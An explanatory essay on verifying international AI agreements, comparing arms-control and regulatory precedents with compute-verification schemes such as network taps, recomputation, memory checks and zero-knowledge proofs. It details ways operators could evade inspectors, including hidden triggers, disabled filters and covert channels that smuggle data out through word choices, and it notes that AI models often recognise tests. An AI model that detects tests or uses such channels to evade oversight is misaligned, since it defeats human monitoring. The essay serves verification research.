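The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that it did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. American warships carry a launcher called the Mk 41, which can fire either Tomahawk cruise missiles or interceptors, which shoot down other missiles. The treaty allowed this at sea, but the United States then planned to put Mk 41 launchers on land, at missile defence sites in Romania and Poland called Aegis Ashore. Russia argued that the treaty would ban these as land-based cruise missile launchers.

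The United States based its reply on how Aegis Ashore was configured. The Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* quotes Brian McKeon of the Pentagon, who conceded that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser" but said it lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a Tomahawk missile. He added that nobody had ever tested it with one.

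Russia had no way to check this, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. Inspectors might have been able to confirm that some hardware was missing, but to check the software they would have had to study the code of a working missile defence system, which could have helped Russia defeat it. The Arms Control Association wrote in 2014 that it was unclear whether the United States would modify the launcher to remove the capability.

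In February 2019 Russia demanded that the United States destroy the launchers. The United States had accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, and RFE/RL reported that Romania's foreign minister called the demand an excuse for Russia's own violations. He may have been right about the motive, but Russia's doubt was reasonable because the American assurance depended on things Russia couldn't see.

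The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test* (Dahlgren, 2019) reports that on 18 August the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land, and that the missile flew more than 500 km. The test didn't show that the Mk 41s at Aegis Ashore sites could do the same, because the Pentagon could have added the parts it said those launchers lacked. We also can't infer how long a conversion takes from the 16-day gap, since preparations may have begun while the treaty was still in force.

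TWZ's *Let's Talk About The Post-INF Treaty U.S. Test Of A Ground-Launched Tomahawk* describes the choice of launcher as a message that played on Russia's fears. It adds that using Mk 41 launchers would take much less development than a new mobile launcher. Russia's deputy foreign minister took the test as proof that Washington had long been preparing to abandon the treaty.

A test could not have settled the dispute earlier. Firing a Tomahawk from land would have broken the treaty, and a failed launch would have proved little because Russia could have suspected the United States of staging the failure.

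### Differences that a satellite can see

*SALT II* (1979), an agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, had a better rule for weapons that look alike. It listed types of heavy bomber, the American B-52 and B-1 and two Soviet types, and every bomber of those types counted toward the limit, whatever its owner planned to do with it. The agreed statements, reproduced by FAS, made an exception for aircraft with "functionally related observable differences". These are features that outsiders can see and that affect whether the plane can do a heavy bomber's job, such as a missing bomb bay but not a painted stripe.

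Under the rule, a plane counted unless its owner built in a visible difference. If the INF Treaty had included a similar rule, every Mk 41 on land would have counted as a cruise missile launcher until the United States made it look different.

The US Air Force also gave the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles a curved fairing where each wing met the body, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. The fairing only marked the bombers, and a bomber without it could still have carried cruise missiles. The United States never ratified SALT II, though both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years.

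The rule didn't help with the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that could fly several kinds of mission, because the two sides disagreed about what it was for. The United States eventually agreed not to count it as a heavy bomber. Stephen Croker, who studied the dispute while the treaty was still under debate, found that the Backfire had become a favourite argument of the treaty's opponents. He concluded that attempts to deal with such "gray area" weapons had been neither simple nor successful.

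### Bolted tubes and missing switches

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, let inspectors look at the equipment up close. Each side could have up to 800 launchers, counting missile silos, submarine tubes and bombers. A launcher stopped counting toward the limit once its owner had made it unable to fire a nuclear weapon. The United States converted 56 submarine tubes and 41 B-52 bombers. Russia disputed all 97 conversions, equal to about 12% of the limit.

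Technicians disabled the submarine tubes by removing the gas generators that eject the missile and bolting the covers shut, according to *New START controversies* (2018), an analysis by the independent website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. On the bombers, they removed a switch that enables nuclear weapons, blocked the space with a plate and capped the wires, according to a Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

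Russia complained that the United States could reverse the conversions. The Americans replied that the treaty didn't require conversions to be permanent, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted. Both claims were true. But the treaty also required that the other side be able to confirm the result. If the procedure was ambiguous, the owner had to give a demonstration, though the treaty didn't require the demonstration to convince the other side.

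*Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* at first mostly supported Russia's position and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. It softened this view after a reader pointed out that the treaty allowed several procedures, including removing parts. In a reply to readers, the analysis's author recalled that the negotiators had left the procedures loose partly because Russia had found those of an earlier treaty too expensive. The two governments considered issuing a joint statement that they disagreed, but never did.

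Verification under New START worked fairly well while it lasted. The two sides carried out 328 inspections in all, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). An inspector could see whether a launch tube had a gas generator, which is much easier than reading code. But the American argument relied on continued inspections, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

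New START expired on 5 February 2026. The US Air Force then said it could make its entire B-52 fleet nuclear-capable again if the president ordered it, including the 30 bombers in service that had been converted to carry only conventional weapons. This statement confirmed that the conversions were reversible, but it isn't evidence that the United States cheated while the treaty was in force.

Experts still disagree about how hard the work would be. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, thought technicians could probably do it fairly easily, while Adam Smith, a senior Democrat in Congress, said it would cost a great deal. The status of the submarines is also uncertain. Semafor reported in February that the Navy had begun loading more missiles onto some of them (*US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal*, 2026). But in October Howard, a naval officer, still counted only 20 working tubes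 out of 24 on each boat (*Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, 2026).

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that software can defeat an inspection even when the inspector has the right equipment and legal authority. American regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide, which contributes to smog, a car may emit. They tested cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect a test, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company sold about 482,000 of these cars in the United States from 2008 onwards.

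Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found the problem in 2014 by driving three diesel cars around California with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed the official laboratory test. The BMW's result showed that a diesel car could meet the standard on the road, so the instruments and routes had not caused the Volkswagens' high readings.

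The researchers found the discrepancy in road tests, but the tests couldn't show whether Volkswagen had cheated or just built a bad engine. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulators tested the cars again and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted what the software did only after the regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesels for sale.

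Regulators had missed the software for about six years because they relied on a test that the company knew in advance. The EPA then told all carmakers that it was adding tests to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. AI testers have a similar problem, since recent models often recognise tests. Their job is also harder in one way, because a car pollutes whenever someone drives it, whereas a dangerous AI ability may not show until someone asks for it.

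### Fingerprints on the casino floor

Gambling regulators check software directly. *Gaming Authentication Terminal* (2023), by GLI, a company that tests gambling machines, describes the process. A laboratory examines a slot machine's program and issues a fingerprint of the approved version. An inspector can later compute the fingerprint of the program in a machine on the casino floor and compare the two.

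This works partly because the rules cover much more than one file. Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* defines a control program as any software that affects the result of a bet, including the software for random numbers, payouts and accounts. South Dakota's *S.D. Admin. R. 20:18:17:02* requires the machine to stop if a file fails its check and stay stopped until someone fixes the error. The machine must also display the fingerprint of any file on demand. If memory can be changed while it is in the machine, the operator may change it only after opening a protected compartment, and only by a method the state commission controls.

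In the earlier example, a fingerprint of the weights couldn't distinguish the two AI racks. A check like South Dakota's would also cover the settings, filters and tools, so the rack without a filter would fail. But AI companies change these often, and each change would need a new approval. A slot machine also does only one job, so the laboratory knows much better than AI testers do what to test before it approves the program.

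GLI is paid to certify machines, so it isn't a neutral judge of how often the checks catch cheating. The checks haven't stopped all fraud. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's own regulator whose job was to look for flaws in slot machine software, rigged machines to pay out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. Rival states would worry even more about an inspector who knew their systems that well.

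### A limit that its maker removed by accident

In 2021 the chip company Nvidia tried to stop people from buying its new RTX 3060, a graphics card meant for video games, to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card ran games normally but mined at half speed. Some researchers want a similar restriction on AI chips, so that they run permitted work and block the rest.

According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limit relied on a secure exchange between the chip, the card's built-in software and the driver, the program through which a computer controls the card. But within weeks, a test version of the driver came out that let the card mine at full speed on some computers. Nvidia said the driver had accidentally included internal development code that removed the limit. It withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining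 Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that copies were already all over the internet.

The company had made an exception to the limit for its own engineers and then accidentally made that exception public, so nobody had to break the limit. Any chip that accepts instructions from its maker has this weakness. It would be more serious between rival states, because a government could order a domestic chip company to make an exception for the country's army. The other side would have to check every piece of software that the chip accepts, including future updates.

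The failure was at least easy to detect, because anyone could buy the card and its intended mining speed was publicly known. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that two technology websites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, ran the driver and saw the mining speed go up.

### What rival states could copy

The cases differ in four conditions that seem to have helped.

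| Case | Visible physical difference | Testing in real use | Control of the whole device | Legal power over the maker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mk 41 on land | No | Not while the treaty lasted | No | No | Never settled |
| SALT II bombers | Yes | No | No | No | Satellites could tell marked planes apart |
| New START conversions | Yes, but reversible | No | No | No | Inspectors could check, but Russia still objected |
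| Volkswagen in the laboratory | No | No | No | Yes | Regulators missed the software |
| Volkswagen on the road | No | Yes | No | Yes | Researchers found the excess and regulators got an admission |
| Slot machines | Protected compartment | No | Yes | Yes | Routine checks, with some fraud |
| Nvidia's mining limit | No | Yes | Only by the maker | No | The maker removed it by accident |

Six cases are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most. They were also chosen because they are well known, so they probably leave out successes that drew little attention and cheating that was never discovered. Still, a physical difference is the only condition that rival states have clearly met, and it helps because it takes time to undo.

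Suppose inspectors arrive at random, on average once a month, and an operator must leave a part visibly out of place for 30 days to cheat. The chance of at least one visit in that period is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. An operator who only has to switch a filter back on runs almost no such risk.

An agreement could therefore try to tie a software setting to a physical object that inspectors can check. For example, it could require the filter to run in a separate sealed box, with every cable to the racks passing through it. Inspectors would look for broken seals and extra cables, much as arms inspectors looked for gas generators in submarine launch tubes. They would still have to trust the software in the box and reseal the box after every update. The box also wouldn't limit how long the model worked on a problem or which tools it used inside the racks.

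AI services that anyone can buy can be tested in real use. A foreign government could pose as an ordinary customer and ask forbidden questions, much as the American researchers drove ordinary cars on ordinary roads. This could reveal a missing filter on the public service, but it would show nothing about a copy of the model that the company or the army kept for itself. An army would not let a rival run tests in its data centre.

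Controlling the whole device would be even harder. A casino accepts such control because it needs a licence, but a state that accepted it would be letting a rival decide which programs its computers may run. Rival states also have no legal power over each other's manufacturers. When Russia disliked the American conversions, it could complain or leave the treaty, but it couldn't block any sales. Each government could license and inspect its own AI companies, and the other could check that it did. That might work if a company were cheating its government, but not if the government were helping it cheat.

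### A trial that would show more

Governments could test how well any of these methods work before relying on them. Some hosts would have to cheat, which was not required in the trial visits for the biological weapons protocol. Engineers from one country would run a small cluster under an agreed limit, and a sealed random draw would determine each week whether they complied with it or broke it. Inspectors from the other country would use only the access that the agreement allowed, then judge whether the engineers had complied.

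If the inspectors caught 20 cheats out of 20, the organisers could be 95% confident only that the true detection rate was above 86%. To show with the same confidence that it was above 95%, the inspectors would have to catch 59 in a row. The honest weeks would matter as much as the cheats, because they would show how often the inspectors accused someone who was complying.

A simpler trial could measure how quickly an operator can undo a limit by timing technicians as they restore the forbidden configuration on a sealed or modified rack. Both governments would have learned more from a similar test on one B-52 than from years of argument about whether the conversions were reversible. The parties to a trial should also agree beforehand what result would count as a pass, since New START set no such standard for its demonstrations.

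Even a good trial would probably overstate how well inspectors can detect cheating, because a government that had found an effective way to cheat would have a strong reason not to use it in front of its rival.

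## Whether computations can be checked without exposing secrets

Governments need a method to test before they can run such trials. The most developed proposal is to verify what computers ran rather than what a model could do. An agreement could allow only approved models with approved settings, and inspectors would then have to check whether each declared machine ran what its owner reported.

The records that could verify a computation include the model's weights and code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments may one day guard these as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons. Any check therefore has to work without letting inspectors read the records.

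### One scheme, step by step

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one of the most detailed schemes. It assumes that the operator and the inspectors belong to rival states and that neither side trusts a chip the other has made.

Before using a model, the operator gives the inspectors a commitment, or fingerprint, of the model's weights, code and configuration, which doesn't reveal their contents. Testers examine the model in that configuration, and if it passes, the fingerprint goes on an approved list.

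Technicians then fit a network tap to every cable that carries data into or out of a group of AI servers. The tap computes a fingerprint of each batch of data and sends the inspectors only the fingerprints, while the operator stores the data. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can check that it contains only fingerprints. The splitter is just strands of glass fused together, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.

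An operator might try to hide messages in ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a network tap that makes this harder. Network messages contain fields that a sender can fill almost freely, and the gaps between messages can also carry a code. The tap overwrites the free fields with random numbers and sends the messages on at fixed times. The two sides generate the random numbers together, so neither can use them as a code.

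Days or months later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator loads the data into a sealed room inside its own data centre, whereas Harack and colleagues would send it to a neutral site. The room contains at least three sets of computers, which belong to the operator, the inspectors and a third party. These computers check that the data matches the fingerprints. If it doesn't, or if the operator can't produce it, the operator fails the check.

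The next step is to recompute answers that, according to the record, the approved model gave. Each of the three sets of computers runs the approved model on a recorded question and compares the result with the recorded answer. Fast AI chips do most of the calculation, but nobody has to trust them. A small, simple computer gives them the question without the recorded answer, so a rigged chip can't fake a match. If all three sets agree, a device that the operator controls sends the result out of the room, and the inspectors normally learn only that the sample passed.

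Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. That can be enough to change a word in a model's answer. Cankaya proposes that operators log the type of chip, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips and how many requests the chips handled together, and has used such details to reproduce a small model's calculations exactly.

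### Checking the memory

A cluster could also do hidden work and keep the results inside, where the taps wouldn't detect them. Memory checks are meant to limit this. The inspectors send a short random key, from which the machines must calculate enough data to fill their entire memory, leaving no room for a hidden model. The inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply, which is long enough to look up the data but too short to recalculate it.

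Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports tests by a hardware engineering firm that is developing this method. Amodo estimates that filling the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, so a daily check would use 3% of the machine's time. Filling the disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply after the first few gigabytes. Amodo corrected the times it first published, which did not account for part of the security requirement.

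The machines must all be full at the same moment, or the operator could move hidden files from one to another. Each machine also needs some memory for the basic software that keeps it running. Amodo hopes to get this amount below 1 gigabyte, about a thousandth of the size of a leading open model. But an operator who kept back a gigabyte on each of a thousand machines could store the whole model across them, and a settings file would easily fit on one. Memory checks can therefore interrupt a long hidden training run, but they can't show that nobody switched off a filter for an hour between checks.

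### Which software switches it would catch

The table shows what recomputation would reveal about changes on a declared machine, if the random sample happened to include the affected work.

| Change | What the inspectors would find |
|---|---|
| Different or fine-tuned weights | The approved weights give a different answer |
| Filter switched off | The approved setup blocks a question that the model answered |
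| New instructions or tools | The approved setup gives a different answer, or the record contains text that nobody can explain |
| More computing time for each answer | The record shows the extra tokens, unless the operator splits the task into many short requests |
| Slightly more randomness in the choice of words | Sometimes nothing |
| Forbidden task worded like a permitted one | Nothing, unless someone recognises its purpose |
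| Hidden trigger in the approved weights | Nothing, because the approved model really did give that answer |
| Work whose results never pass through a tap | Nothing, so they need memory checks or power meters |

Inspectors could then tell apart the two racks described earlier. If the second rack had answered a question about growing a pathogen, recomputation with the approved filter would produce a refusal instead. This works only if the filter is part of the recorded system. If nobody asked a forbidden question while it was off, the answers would match and inspectors would not detect that the filter had been off.

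Tests on real models support the first row and the row on randomness. *DiFR* (2025) tested a recomputation method on three open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. When the inspectors' hardware and software closely matched the operator's, the method reliably caught large and small changes. When it had to accept results from several kinds of legitimate hardware and software, it still caught large changes, such as storing the weights much less precisely, but sometimes missed a small change in randomness.

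Inspectors can't determine what an answer was for by recomputing it. Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to catch, and suggests that AI models in the sealed room could search the sampled records for it. But an operator might plant text in the records to mislead these models.

### What a clean sample means

Inspectors can't repeat everything a data centre does, but a fairly small random sample is enough to catch common violations. If a share p of the work units break the rule and inspectors recheck n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

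detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A work unit could be a single answer. Each random unit has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 0.1% of units break the rule and inspectors recheck 5,000, then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.0067 = 99.3%

The size of the data centre hardly affects the chance of detection. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day. Rechecking 5,000 of those requests, or one in 3.4 million, still gives a 99.3% chance of detection.

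This assumes that a recheck always recognises a bad unit. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of detection falls to 92%. Rechecks can also raise false alarms. If one honest unit in 10,000 failed to reproduce because of a fault, 5,000 rechecks would have a 39% chance of producing at least one. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure how often this happens and agree in advance how to investigate, but leaves the details open.

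Sampling is much weaker against rare violations. The long hacking task in the earlier example took about seven chip-hours, while 200,000 chips provide 4.8 million chip-hours a day. If each work unit is one chip-hour, 5,000 rechecks have only a 0.7% chance of including any part of that task. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to repeat more than a third of the day's work. But if an operator ran one such task every day, inspectors would have a 93% chance of catching it within a year. That might deter a state planning a long campaign, but probably not one that needed only one successful attack.

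The 99.3% figure also does not cover undeclared clusters. Suppose a state runs only permitted work on 200,000 declared chips and does its forbidden work on 5,000 hidden ones. Then p is zero on the declared chips, and inspectors could recheck every unit without finding a violation. They would first have to find the hidden chips, using the methods described earlier.

### Smuggling out an answer

The taps are meant to stop an operator from secretly sending the results of hidden work out of the cluster. If inspectors have to tolerate small rounding differences, the operator can encode data in its choices between nearly equally likely words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in less than three days.

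That is a worst case, in which the cluster is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. Exact recomputation would close most of this channel. Other channels are much slower. For example, an operator could fake hardware failures and encode data in where each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 200,000 chips could send only about 1,000 bits a day this way without exceeding the normal failure rate.

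But a dangerous answer is much smaller than a model. One token takes about 17 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at most 17,000 bits. At 40 megabits a second, it would get out in less than a thousandth of a second. Even through the faked failures, someone could get it out in about two weeks. Signals could also escape by radio or through power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping these signals below kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely, but at one kilobit a second the answer would still get out in 17 seconds. The scheme could therefore make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of a cluster, but it offers much less protection against someone trying to get out a single dangerous answer.

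Incoming messages are even harder to control, because customers can type whatever they like. An operator could disguise instructions as customers' questions. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to later work.

### Attested chips and zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation is one of several ways to check a computation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. It describes these as complementary and says the methods vary in maturity. Cankaya's scheme arguably uses all three, since it needs guards and inspectors, mathematical fingerprints, and equipment in the data centre.

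Attestation, in which the chip itself signs a report of what it is running, would need much less extra equipment. Companies have their own reasons to want it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers, Anthropic has promised a prototype that would tie a model's answers to a specific set of weights. This would help the company detect tampering by its own staff. Baker and colleagues think security features in chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any technical method.

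Inspectors who rely on attestation have to trust the chip's maker and whoever holds its secret keys. According to the workshop account, current versions also offer little protection against skilled physical attacks and generally don't suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The account concludes that attestation alone is probably not enough against a state that controls the data centre. A company checking its own cloud provider can accept these weaknesses more easily than a government checking a rival.

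A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret numbers in it. An operator could prove that the approved weights produced a recorded answer, and the inspectors could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any chip. Inspectors would then not need their computers in a sealed room.

Making the proof takes a lot of computing. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. The chip could do the original calculation in less than a second. But inspectors need proofs only for a sample, and about 47 chips could make 5,000 such proofs in a day. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long, so the same sample would need about 465 chips, or 0.23% of a cluster of 200,000. That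 is a manageable share, though the estimate assumes that a trend in small models continues in much larger ones.

Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than the computing power that proofs require. Zero-knowledge proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the calculation in the proof differs slightly from the one the chip performed. Most current proof systems also reveal the model's design, such as its number of layers. A proof about one answer doesn't show that the cluster did nothing else, so inspectors would still need taps and memory checks.

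### Warheads behind an information barrier

Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem for three decades. A radiation detector could help an inspector confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but its readings would reveal secrets about the design. An information barrier is a device that analyses the readings and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. One American system, CIVET, used simple hardware that both sides could inspect and software that they would write together. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware for a single task, analysing a compressed version of the warhead's radiation readings.

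Each side had reason to distrust a device that the other had built or handled. The host couldn't rule out that it was secretly storing or transmitting the readings, or the inspector that it would give a positive result for an empty container. Opening the device would not rule out tampering, because researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. This leaves the circuit's layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. A review quoted by Cankaya found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. Cankaya judges that nuclear researchers have failed to build a device that both sides trust, except for extremely simple chips.

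Cankaya therefore drops the shared device and has each side's computers check the other's. This is easier with AI records than with warheads, because both sides can work from exact copies of the same file, whereas two detectors never give quite the same reading. But the task is far more complicated, because TRIS had to analyse one set of readings, while the computers in the sealed room would have to run a leading model and judge what its answers were for.

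The inspectors' computers would also handle the operator's most valuable secrets. They could be programmed to leak those secrets one bit at a time by disagreeing with the other computers, since the inspectors would see that the check had produced no verdict. Cankaya suggests limiting how many such faults the two sides will tolerate. The limit would have to be low, because 128 faults could reveal a typical encryption key.

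Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic, arguing that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of AI verification would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. That preparation includes secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. But nuclear inspectors have succeeded mostly by counting launchers and measuring material. Information barriers are closer to what AI inspectors would need, and their history is much less encouraging.

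### The 2026 pilots

Engineers have started building parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the recomputation method from *DiFR* on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo has published its results on memory checks but has not yet published results showing how often the whole system detects cheating.

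Amodo has also built a prototype that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from ordinary use. This supports the earlier suggestion that inspectors could restrict connections between chips instead of examining what the chips compute. These limits wouldn't stop an operator from switching off a filter, because that doesn't require a faster connection.

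The startup Lucid Computing is testing a different combination of methods on two servers with eight H100 chips each. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the servers do real work at a government-funded research institute. Lucid's equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. It relies mainly on attestation, power measurements and monitoring of network traffic, though Lucid plans to add recomputation.

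The institute runs a red team, which will try to defeat the system by faking attestations and power readings, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance, and the two organisations agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. This is a much tougher test than the trial visits for the biological weapons protocol. The project is due to take 18 months and hasn't published any results yet.

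Lucid's targets for its system are modest. One is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. At a site with 40,000 chips, a 10% error could hide the work of 4,000, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The system must also detect network traffic above an agreed level and chips moved without permission. The published targets don't include a minimum detection rate for forbidden work or a limit on false alarms. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

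Daley describes a study of minimal disclosure that developed a way to measure and reduce the information leaked in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Engineers can improve on this work, but as Daley points out, it doesn't show that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

Answers that each reveal almost nothing can reveal much more when combined. Daley warns that a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could store this information and analyse it later with better AI. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

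### Results that would count against a state

The results would be convincing only if the red team had the powers of a state. It should control the building and the staff, have months to practise on a copy of the system, and supply some of the equipment, since a government might plant flaws before delivery. The organisers should report whether the team was caught and how many bits it smuggled out before anyone noticed. A system that let out a million bits might be good enough to verify a ban on secret training but useless for verifying a ban on giving certain advice.

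The test would also have to include a lot of honest work. Inspectors who recheck 5,000 units a day do about 1.8 million rechecks a year. To be 95% confident of averaging no more than one false alarm a year, the organisers would need to recheck about 5.5 million units of honest work without a false alarm. That work should span different models, chips and software, because *DiFR* found small changes harder to spot when the honest systems varied.

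A separate team should play inspectors who are trying to steal secrets. In each round, the operator could run one of two models, chosen at random, and the team would guess which one from everything that left the building. If the team guessed right in about 200 of 400 rounds, the organisers could be fairly confident that its true success rate was below 55%, compared with 50% for pure chance. They should repeat the test with other secrets, such as the amount of training or the number of customers, because equipment that hides the model may still reveal these.

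Finally, the results would have to hold on thousands of chips in several buildings, and experts from both countries would have to reproduce them. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty. AI changes much faster than seismology, so the tests would need to be shorter, and engineers would have to repeat them whenever the chips or software changed.

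## Whether governments would accept AI verification and act on it in time

Even if a verification system passed tests like these, governments would have to let it into their data centres and decide what to do about its findings. Experts can advise on those decisions but can't make them. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem in 1963, when they argued over how many inspections a year would be enough to police a ban on nuclear tests.

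### Three inspections or seven

The two governments were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site to find out which it was, but they might also use the visit to spy. Daley writes that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal.

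Neither number came from a technical expert, and an expert couldn't have settled the dispute. Suppose instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors always recognise a test site when they visit one. Three random visits have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55% chance. If only one tremor is a secret test, the chances fall to 6% and 14%. A seismologist can calculate these chances but can't determine from them whether a 55% risk of exposure would deter a government, or whether the extra assurance is worth four more visits by possible spies.

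Supporters and opponents of a test ban could both use scientific uncertainty to argue their case. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents could assume the conditions most favourable to cheating and treat any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters could stress how difficult the method was and what a state risked if caught.

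Daley expects the same argument over any limit on training compute. Governments would have to decide how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of an agreement would have the easier job, because they could always describe another way to cheat.

### How the problems feed each other

Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, so they can't remove all doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, politicians, soldiers and officials who must consent to the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government fear spying even more.

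Better monitoring technology may lead governments to accept verification sooner, but it could also make an agreement harder to reach. Software that is good at spotting a forbidden training run in a data centre's records is probably also good at working out from those records how a rival's laboratory operates. That gives the rival a reason to hand over fewer records.

The talks on the biological weapons protocol partly followed Daley's cycle, since the United States helped to weaken the inspections and then objected that they wouldn't catch cheats. But in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States reduced its inspection demands once it realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American sites. A government that must accept the same inspections it demands has a reason to demand less, which Daley's cycle leaves out. This restraint is weaker when one side has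 much less to hide than the other.

Daley hopes to slow the cycle rather than break it. He suggests that a panel of experts trusted by both sides should test suspected ways of cheating, disclose who paid for the work and have others repeat it. The panel could publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep the methods secret so that cheats couldn't use them. Anyone demanding more access would then need evidence from a test. This might expose demands that opponents made only to kill the agreement, but Daley accepts that the plan fails if either government distrusts the panel.

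### What AI workers have asked for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists signatories including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

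This request is narrow, with no limit or deadline and no call for any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later. In the statement, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories argue that society may need "the option to buy time", and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

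Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone stopped. Verification could help because a company would be more willing to slow down if it could see its rivals doing so. But the signatories work for companies, and verification between states depends on governments that haven't yet said they want it.

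### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

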